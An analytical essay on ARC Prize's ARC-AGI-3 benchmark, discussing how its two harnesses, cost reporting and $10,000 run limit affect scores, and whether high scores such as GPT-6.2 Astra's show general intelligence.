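ARC Prize presents the scores poorly, given that it promised clear labels. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference between the two harnesses, but someone who looks only at the results list won't see the explanation. The list gives, for example, 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.05% for Grok 4.7. Either score could come from a model with limited ability and a good memory, or from a more capable model that repeatedly lost its notes.

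The best models improved enormously, even if we ignore results from the Provider Adapter harness. The highest score in the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to about 80% in November. The prompt changed in June, but the highest score still rose from 1.5% to about 80% after that. The improvement has not reached every model. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, slightly below the best score at launch.

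### Does the Standard harness favour some models?

The Standard harness gives every provider the same interface, but it may still favor some models. A model that tends to write out its reasoning in its replies will keep more of it from turn to turn than one that reasons privately and gives short answers.

The scores fit this explanation quite well. Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points lower in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter harness. The difference was 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT and Gemini were also the two families that ARC Prize had found replying with bare actions in the spring.

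The ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by two in the other harness. The 11-point lead is suggestive at best, given the illustrative standard errors of 5 to 7 points for a difference between two models in the middle of the scale. The two-point gap is between scores near 100% and means little in practice.

Fable 5.2 may be better at deciding what to write down, which is a useful skill and arguably part of intelligence, so the whole effect shouldn't be treated as bias. People who hand over a job halfway through also differ in how well they write notes. But the Standard harness can't separate this skill from a habit of giving short replies, which companies may encourage because customers like them.

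ARC Prize could separate habit from ability by requiring every model to write a summary of the game at fixed intervals, say every 20 turns, and carrying it forward to later turns. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon then caught up with Fable 5.2, their lower scores would have come mostly from habit. If they stayed behind, the gap would look more like a difference in ability.

The Provider Adapter harness also has fairness problems. Companies offer different features, so comparing two companies means comparing each model together with its provider's features, and a provider with no such features gets no help. ARC Prize also can't see everything that happens during compaction. A company could train its summarising system to record facts that matter in puzzle games, while offering it to every customer as a general feature. This would break Chollet's rule against settings developed for ARC-AGI-3,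 but it would be very hard to detect.

On balance, the provider's own settings are fairer for comparing a model with people, who keep their memories, and for telling customers what they will get. The Standard harness is useful for testing whether a model can manage with only its own notes, but a low score there is weak evidence that the model can't learn the games. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort in the Standard harness and 98.0% on the same games when it could remember what it had learned.

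## Money, computing and thinking time

GPT-6 Astra's best runs cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $18,817 in the Provider Adapter harness. Neither amount affects the score, which is based on the number of moves, regardless of how much thinking went into them.

### Why thinking is free

The designers wanted a unit that people and machines share. A key press is the same event for both, whereas a person's thoughts can't be counted and a minute of human thinking has no agreed equivalent in tokens. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, counting actions allows "a standardized comparison between biological and artificial agents". ARC Prize says that cost measures the computing a system used, while actions measure how much experience of the game it needed. Chollet's definition of intelligence also leaves out computing.

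Thinking also can't replace experience entirely, because no amount of it will reveal what an unfamiliar button does. Schema can search thousands of simulated moves without penalty, but the search is useless until Schema's program describes the game correctly, and the facts in that program come from real moves.

Extra thinking can reduce the number of real moves a player needs. Suppose 1,000 rules could explain what a player has seen so far. A player who tests them one at a time may need 999 moves. A player who works out what every rule predicts, and can always find a move that rules out half of those remaining, needs about ten. The second player deserves a better score for learning more from each move. But the score would be the same whether the player found those moves through a quick insight or by computing thousands of predictions at great expense.

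Models can differ enormously in how much thinking they do on the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. Scores based only on answers or moves don't reflect that difference. This is awkward for ARC Prize, because its definition of AGI requires learning "as efficiently as a human can", and most people would expect efficiency to include the amount of thinking.

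### The leaderboard's cost axis

ARC Prize addresses this by reporting cost separately from the score. Its leaderboard plots score against cost, and lines connect results from the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize calculates cost from the provider's public retail prices, usually a rate per million tokens. Outsiders can check these prices, but AI companies rarely disclose what it costs them to run a model.

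Cost became an issue in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize then required any reported result to include a measure of efficiency, such as cost.

The same test shows that the estimated cost of a run can change greatly even when the run itself does not. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate one. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the larger version began at about $3,000 per puzzle and rose to possibly $30,000 a few months later. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560.

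ARC Prize's table still seems to mix two of these prices. It lists $66,772 for the 111 million tokens the smaller version used on the public puzzles, or about $600 per million. At $80 per million, those tokens would cost $8,880.

Even a settled price is only a rough guide to the computing behind it. It can include a profit or be set below cost. A company that halves its prices improves its model's position on the chart without making the model any more efficient. Two companies can also charge different amounts to run the same open model. Prices are a poor measure of energy use because they also cover chips, buildings and staff. The cost of a run also excludes the cost of training the model, which ARC Prize's rules don't limit.

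With those reservations, the fall in cost on the older puzzles is still impressive:

| Benchmark | When tested | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, smaller version | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
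| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |

The Claude Opus 4 result comes from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, and the Opus 4.8 results from its announcement of that model's scores. In 2024, ARC Prize estimated that paying a person to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle cost roughly $5, so Opus 4.8 was already much cheaper than a person. GPT-6.2 has since reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize's results list gives no costs.

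Spending more doesn't always raise scores. In June 2025, o3-pro cost nine times as much per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as o3 at high effort ($7.55 against $0.83) and scored lower, 4.9% against 6.5%.

### What GPT-6 Astra's runs cost

ARC Prize published the cost of all 12 of Astra's runs on the 55 semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $49,791 | $23,457 |
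| Low | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |

In the Provider Adapter harness, every increase in reasoning effort made the run cheaper. In the Standard harness the pattern was less regular, but maximum effort was again the cheapest. This is probably because the model reprocesses the game's recent history on every turn, so each extra move costs money. More reasoning per move can therefore lower the total cost if it reduces the number of moves. For Astra, fewer moves and lower cost seem to go together, which makes the uncounted thinking less worrying. This may not be true of other models, or of harnesses that run long searches between moves.

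The best Standard run cost about $475 per game, and the best Provider Adapter run cost about $342. ARC Prize compares these costs with the pay of its human testers, about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. By that measure, Astra cost 37 times as much as a person when run in the Standard harness and 27 times as much in the Provider Adapter harness.

But people often failed to finish a game. If they finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game cost ARC Prize about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra scored 99.9% in the $342 run, so it must have finished essentially every game. It therefore cost about ten times as much as a person for each finished game. The difference would be smaller still if people finish fewer of the hidden games.

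ARC Prize also estimates the energy a tester's brain uses. It assumes a brain runs on 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize suggests that this energy cost is a closer comparison with AI than the testers' fee, most of which pays for their time and willingness to take part.

Astra's $342 is about half a million times as much as 0.067 cents, but that ratio means very little because it compares a retail price with the cost of electricity. A fair comparison would require knowing how much electricity the data centre used during Astra's run, which ARC Prize doesn't report. Anyone making the comparison would also have to decide whether to include the energy used by the rest of the tester's body, since the brain depends on it to play the game.

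The three figures are useful for different questions. Someone deciding whether to use Astra or hire a person should compare the $342 with the $12.78, or with the $35 per finished game. The 0.067 cents shows that this kind of thinking can need very little energy. None of the figures measures how well Astra learns from experience, which is the purpose of the action count.

### The $10,000 limit

As of November 2026, ARC Prize's own testing policy limited the cost of a single run on the semi-private set to $10,000. All 12 runs exceeded that limit. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332 and its most expensive cost nearly $50,000.

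The limit is partly meant to stop companies from getting high scores just by spending more on computing. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop, says the limit prevents AI labs from "drowning the benchmark in compute". The digest adds that an AGI would not be economically useful if it cost $50 million to replace an hour of human work. ARC Prize, a small nonprofit, also has to control its own spending.

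ARC Prize hasn't explained the exception in the policy or in its announcement of Astra's results. The policy describes both harnesses and refers readers to the Astra announcement, so ARC Prize revised it after testing Astra but kept the $10,000 rule. The leaderboard page also mentions both harnesses and still says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

The limit may be out of date. ARC Prize was already using it in 2024, when a run consisted of 100 static puzzles and $10,000 allowed $100 for each. In a run of 55 games, it allows $182 per game, and a game can take hundreds of turns. A less likely explanation is that the limit applies to what ARC Prize actually spends, while the published costs use retail prices. The Foundation accepts free credits from AI companies, so it may have paid much less.

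The spending limit was easier to stay within when models were bad at the games. At launch, testing each of the four leading models cost less than $10,000. A weak model soon uses up its allowed moves and its game ends, but a stronger one reaches the later levels, so testing it costs more.

If ARC Prize had enforced its $10,000 limit, Astra could have played only 21 games in its best Standard run and 29 in its best Provider Adapter run, based on each run's average cost per game. If the unplayed games had counted as zero, its scores would have been about 24% and 53% instead of 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize was right to let the runs finish, but it should change the rule or state the exception.

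### Report the cost, cap it or include it in the score?

A benchmark designer could *report cost beside the score*, as ARC Prize does. This rewards both strong systems and cheap ones, and lets readers decide how much a few extra points are worth. For example, Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Its 44% on the public puzzles would look poor in a ranking by score, but the whole run cost 67 cents. However, people tend to repeat the highest score and forget the price, so companies still have a strong incentive to spend whatever it takes.

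A designer could instead *cap the cost*. This rewards the best score within a fixed budget but gives no credit for spending less. The ARC Prize competition works this way. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each. In 2025, the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle.

Such a cap encourages a lot of engineering. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry had four graphics cards and twelve hours, and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder compressed the model, moved part of its working memory off the graphics cards, and trained a small helper model that sped up the main model by drafting text in advance. This work is useful but has little to do with how well a system learns from experience.

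In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that high accuracy on the older puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently still needed fundamental science and new ideas. By December, according to ARC Prize's results, four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the best had reached 91.25%. Frieder's account suggests that engineering went further than Chollet and colleagues expected. Much better open models had also become available, which helped, and the cap doesn't count the cost of training them.

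Whether a run meets a dollar cap also depends on token prices. ARC Prize accepted o3's 75.7% in 2024 because the run cost less than the $10,000 limit. The same run would have cost about $20,000 at the rate still listed in ARC Prize's table, about $600 per million tokens, but only $2,680 at $80 per million. A cap on hardware and hours avoids this problem, but it excludes commercial models unless their makers provide the models themselves.

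The most ambitious option is to *include cost in the score*, which requires the designer to choose how to weigh ability against cost. One simple rule would multiply the score by the human cost divided by the AI's cost, as RHAE does with action counts. Astra's 99.9% would become 3.7% if the human cost were the $12.78 fee, or 0.0002% if it were the cost of the brain's electricity. Under either version, a system that scored 10% but cost no more than a person would beat Astra, and OpenAI could double Astra's score by halving its prices.

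RHAE can include action counts in the score because a move is the same for everyone and has no market price. Computing has no such unit, and even tokens aren't equivalent, since a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Reporting cost beside the score is therefore the best of these rules for a test of learning, especially if ARC Prize also publishes the tokens and time used in every run, because those figures don't change when a company changes its prices.

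## Whether a high score shows general intelligence

GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but no scoring rule can determine whether a system that wins all these games has general intelligence. Psychologists call this a question of *construct validity*: whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so every test of it has to rely on something observable, which may not match intelligence itself. For example, a maths exam full of long word problems partly measures reading.

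Researchers check a test's construct validity by asking whether its tasks cover everything its name refers to, and whether people who do well on it also do well on other measures of the same thing. Abstract puzzles pass the second check quite well, because people who are good at them also tend to be good at vocabulary, memory and arithmetic. A short puzzle test can therefore support a broad conclusion about a person, but this may not hold for machines. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but had none of the other abilities that usually accompany chess skill in people.

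ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, *as efficiently* as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test efficiency thoroughly but cover very few kinds of skill. All of them use the same small screen and at most seven controls, and nothing happens between moves. They involve no language, nobody to persuade or cooperate with, and nothing to remember for longer than one game.

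The games test only part of goal-setting, because the player has to discover a goal that someone else chose. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation lists goal-setting as one of the four parts of "agentic intelligence", alongside exploration, modelling, and planning and execution. It describes goal-setting as deciding what to aim for, based partly on the agent's "own intrinsic drive". In every game, however, the designer fixed the winning condition in advance, and the prompt instructs the model to win. The games don't test whether a model can choose its own goal, as a person does when deciding to learn the piano or start a business.

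### What ARC Prize claims

ARC Prize formally claims only that its benchmark series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. A system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on hidden games that it sees for the first time, so the result applies to those games rather than to intelligence in general. When GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It also cited its warning at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

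ARC Prize goes further in the April report, where it writes that the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". If a score of 0.5% meant that models were far from general intelligence, readers will naturally conclude that 99.9% means they have reached it. ARC Prize can reject that conclusion only by treating low and high scores differently.

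A system that can't learn games that ordinary people can learn isn't generally intelligent by ARC Prize's definition, but a system that can learn them may still lack other abilities. In the same way, someone who fails an eye test shouldn't drive, but passing one doesn't make anybody a good driver. Willison (2025) quotes Chollet making this argument about ARC-AGI-1. Failing it meant a "near-total inability to adapt" to unfamiliar situations. Passing it meant that a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, but revealed "rather little" about how close the system was to a human.

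A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge compared ARC-AGI with the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in which tests can refute a theory but never prove it, and concluded that even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant".

Passing a test is evidence of an ability if a system without that ability would probably have failed. Suppose you think there's a 10% chance that a new model can learn as broadly as a person, and that such a model would certainly pass. A pass should raise your estimate to 18% if a narrower model would have a 50% chance of passing, and to 69% if a narrower model would have only a 5% chance.

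Narrow systems have done surprisingly well on the older puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model many times larger, had scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2025. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The three scores come from different sets of puzzles, but neither small system could do most of what Opus 4 did for its users.

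ARC-AGI-3 seems harder to pass with a specialised system. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview, was a specialised search program guided by a small neural network, and it scored only 12.58%. Frieder's entry in the 2026 competition, which scored much higher, was built on a large language model. A high score on the games is therefore better evidence of broad ability than a high score on the puzzles, though a specialised system may eventually do well on the games too.

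### Can a test that keeps changing confirm anything?

Critics of the series complain that whenever AI systems pass one version, ARC Prize replaces it with another that they fail. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so a score near zero at launch is partly a result of how it chose the tasks. Such a score shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is compared with everything AI can already do.

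Chollet's description of the first test has also changed. In 2019 he argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. In January 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI's o3 did well on it, he called it the simplest and most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. The 2019 paper listed many of the test's weaknesses, so this is partly a change of emphasis. But people who remember the earlier claim understandably feel that the standard moved once a machine had met it.

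*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar complaint about the wider debate. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester objects that Marcus helped write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to a list of ten harder tasks. The dates don't support this very well. Marcus published the list in December 2024 and the definition came out in October 2025, so he went back to an older standard rather than inventing a new one after seeing Astra's results.

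ARC Prize answers the complaint by saying that each version isolates an ability that AI still lacks. ARC-AGI-3, for example, added tests of exploring and finding the goal. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2026) says that the earlier versions "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs".

It is fair to say that ARC-AGI "tracked" progress in AI. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and scores jumped only when the first reasoning models appeared. A test that just rewarded size would have missed the difference. The claim that ARC-AGI "predicted" progress is harder to defend, because by the Foundation's own account, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose during the same period in which coding agents became useful, not before it.

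A changing test can also provide evidence that a fixed one can't, namely how long each version lasts. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and o3 scored 75.7% on it five years later. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on it 16 months later. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months. AI companies paid little attention to ARC in its early years, which probably explains part of the trend. Still, if it becomes harder to write a test that people pass and machines fail, the gap between people and machines is probably closing.

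According to TBPN Digest (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's stopping rule is that the field can declare AGI when there are no gaps left for ARC to test. However, designers may fail to find a gap only because they have run out of ideas. The rule also works only if ARC Prize sticks to tasks that ordinary people can do. Otherwise, some task will always be too hard for a machine, and the field could never declare AGI.

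### A low score from a strong model

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July 2026 is the best example of a low score that was easy to misread. OpenAI reports that the model had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematics problem open since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a collection of closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them.

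The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous". The model had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for half a century, yet it did badly on simple games. The original harness caused some of this contrast, but poor memory doesn't fully explain it. Even with its memory settings on, the model scored lower on the games than the average human tester, by OpenAI's own estimate.

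ARC Prize has an explanation for why Sol could score poorly on the games and still prove theorems. Its April report argues that reasoning models can automate work in areas where their training covered the necessary knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. In an unfamiliar game, the model has no knowledge to rely on and can't confirm a theory about the game until it wins a level. If this explanation is right, Sol's game score revealed a real weakness, but one that mattered little for proving theorems.

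The theory that AI reasoning depends heavily on knowledge of the subject looked weaker eight weeks later, when Astra won nearly all of 55 hidden games that were meant to be new to it. Outsiders can't tell whether newer models depend less on prior knowledge or whether Astra's training included enough similar games to supply it. If the training did include them, the theory still holds and the games were less new than ARC Prize intended.

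### A near-perfect score on closed games

A near-perfect score doesn't show that a system can do every task. ARC Prize itself warns that ARC-AGI-3 has "a tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

These properties make learning easier. If a player presses a button and a gate opens, the same button will open it again in the same situation, so the player can learn the rule from one observation. A salesperson who sends the same email to ten customers may get ten different replies and has to judge from many cases what works. The player can also see when a level is over, whereas nobody tells someone writing a business plan that it's finished. A player who makes a mistake loses only some moves or has to restart.

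Marcus called Astra's result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI. He predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and expected Astra to perform best in areas where answers can be checked. He wrote this on the day ARC Prize published the results and labelled it "VERY tentative".

Astra's results on other benchmarks are uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the scores that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works at a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

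This pattern fits Marcus's prediction only loosely. The percentages aren't comparable, because a score of 41% on a hard test can reflect more ability than 97% on an easy one. Tests of computer and command-line work also usually rely on outcomes that software can check, so they provide little evidence about work that can't be checked automatically. Marcus expected trouble with open-ended work, which is also the hardest kind to turn into a benchmark.

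*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers its title question "No", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. The omission is significant because OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. A strong GDPval score would have supported the claim of its president, Greg Brockman, who said of AGI, "I do think we're there."

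### Do high scores go with other abilities?

Researchers usually find out what a test measures by checking which other results its scores correlate with. For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean comparing the scores of 20 or 30 models with their results on other benchmarks and in practical work.

A simple correlation between scores on two benchmarks would be misleading. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks could correlate strongly across models from 2024 to 2026 even if they measured unrelated abilities. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative.

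Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both from July 2026, and Opus 5's official score was about four times Sol's. Sol had just settled a famous conjecture, so it's hard to believe that Opus 5 was four times as capable in general. A comment under Marcus's article cites the testing company Artificial Analysis as ranking Astra below Claude Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks, and adds that Astra did worse than Sol on some tests. If this second-hand report is right, Astra had a huge lead on ARC-AGI-3 but no similar lead elsewhere.

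If a benchmark's results disagree with those of other benchmarks, it may be measuring something they miss, as the ARC Prize Foundation intends, or something that matters little outside the benchmark. To find out which, researchers would need to find practical tasks that require learning an unfamiliar system by experiment, such as working out how to use undocumented software. If ARC-AGI-3 scores predicted success at those tasks better than other benchmarks did, that would strongly support the Foundation's view.

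Switching harnesses reverses the order of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so researchers who compare only a few top models could find a positive or a negative correlation depending on which harness's scores they use.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation's team linked the games to mathematics through two proofs from 2026, OpenAI's for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The team said that both drew on the same "toolkit" as the games: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. This is plausible as a description of research, but Sol proved its conjecture while scoring 7.8% in the official test, so a high game score is not necessary for such a proof. AGI Society points out that an internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped to formalise and check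 it. The internal model has no published ARC-AGI-3 score.

### Other ways to measure general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general measure in 2007. It takes an agent's average performance over every environment that a computer program could produce, giving simpler environments more weight:

> intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × performance

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and performance runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights, 2^-K, would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that mastered only the first would score 0.25, and one that mastered only the other two would score about 0.16.

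This measure is attractive because nobody chooses the tasks, and only a very general learner could do well in all the simple environments. But no one can compute K in general, and its value depends on the programming language. The weights also shrink exponentially as the shortest program gets longer. A game whose shortest program takes 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, would have a weight of 2^(−10,000), so all the games in ARC-AGI-3 together would probably contribute almost nothing. AGI Society mentions a more practical successor, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated interactive environments and adjusts to agents of different levels and speeds.

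*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Marcus helped Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to write, takes the opposite approach. It starts from a leading psychological theory of human abilities and divides intelligence into ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and on-the-spot reasoning. Each area is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

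Such a battery covers far more than ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles mostly test on-the-spot reasoning and so might account for about a tenth of the total. Its main weakness is that it adds up scores for different abilities, so a system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to store long-term memories would score 90%, although it could never learn a job. Using the lowest area score as the overall score would fix this, but then an otherwise brilliant system that couldn't hear would get zero. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework avoids adding scores by describing breadth and level of performance separately, but it doesn't supply a set of tasks.

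AI GameStore uses games that people already play for pleasure and scores systems against the median player. These games are more varied than one studio could produce, and ordinary people have already shown that they can be learned. However, popular games have years of online guides and videos, so a model may know a game's rules and tactics before it starts. ARC Prize worked hard to avoid this problem by keeping its tasks novel.

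Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet about AI in 2027. According to AGI Society, they would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of general intelligence. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem discusses the list on a physics forum. It begins with following the plot of a new film and ends with converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. It also includes writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

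A weakness of the ten tasks is that most people would fail them. Someone who will never win a Nobel Prize still has general intelligence, so the harder tasks measure exceptional talent. Judging whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar is also rather subjective. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra has arguably made progress on two. One is learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solving original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this, but "almost any" game would include fast three-dimensional ones. The other is formalising proofs, as Astra did with the Navier–Stokes result.

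A better test than any of these would combine the breadth of a battery with tasks as new and carefully hidden as ARC Prize's. It would report a separate result for each area instead of one total, so readers could see what a system can't do. The obstacle is cost, since ARC Prize needed a game studio and 486 human testers for one kind of task, and a battery would need something similar for every area.

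### The next benchmark

ARC Prize had started work on ARC-AGI-4 when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and had plans for a fifth version. TBPN Digest reports that ARC Prize intended to release a new version each year for the next two years if AI progress justified it. Faisal says ARC-AGI-4 is planned for the first quarter of 2027 and will address the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces AI systems.

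This would address the most serious limit of the current games, but it would make scoring much harder. Software can check whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 level, but a new idea has no winning condition to check, and a panel of judges would disagree and be influenced by taste. One solution is to set problems where anyone can measure the quality of an answer but nobody knows the best one. For example, a player in a simulated world might have to build a bridge that carries a given load with as little material as possible. Any design could then earn a score, however strange. But a program could also try millions of bridges without having an idea in any ordinary sense, just as StochasticGoose won the 2025 preview by trying huge numbers of moves. The test would therefore again need some penalty for wasted attempts.

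Comparing AI with ordinary people is a bigger problem. Each game in ARC-AGI-3 was finished by at least two members of the public without training. But most people couldn't improve an AI system, so a test of recursive self-improvement would have to compare models with expert researchers. A model that failed such a test might still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can. ARC Prize could keep its definition of AGI by choosing inventions that ordinary people can manage, such as finding a new use for an unfamiliar tool, and trying the tasks on the public first. If it chooses tasks that only experts can do, the series will no longer measure the gap between AI and the general human ability that its definition describes.
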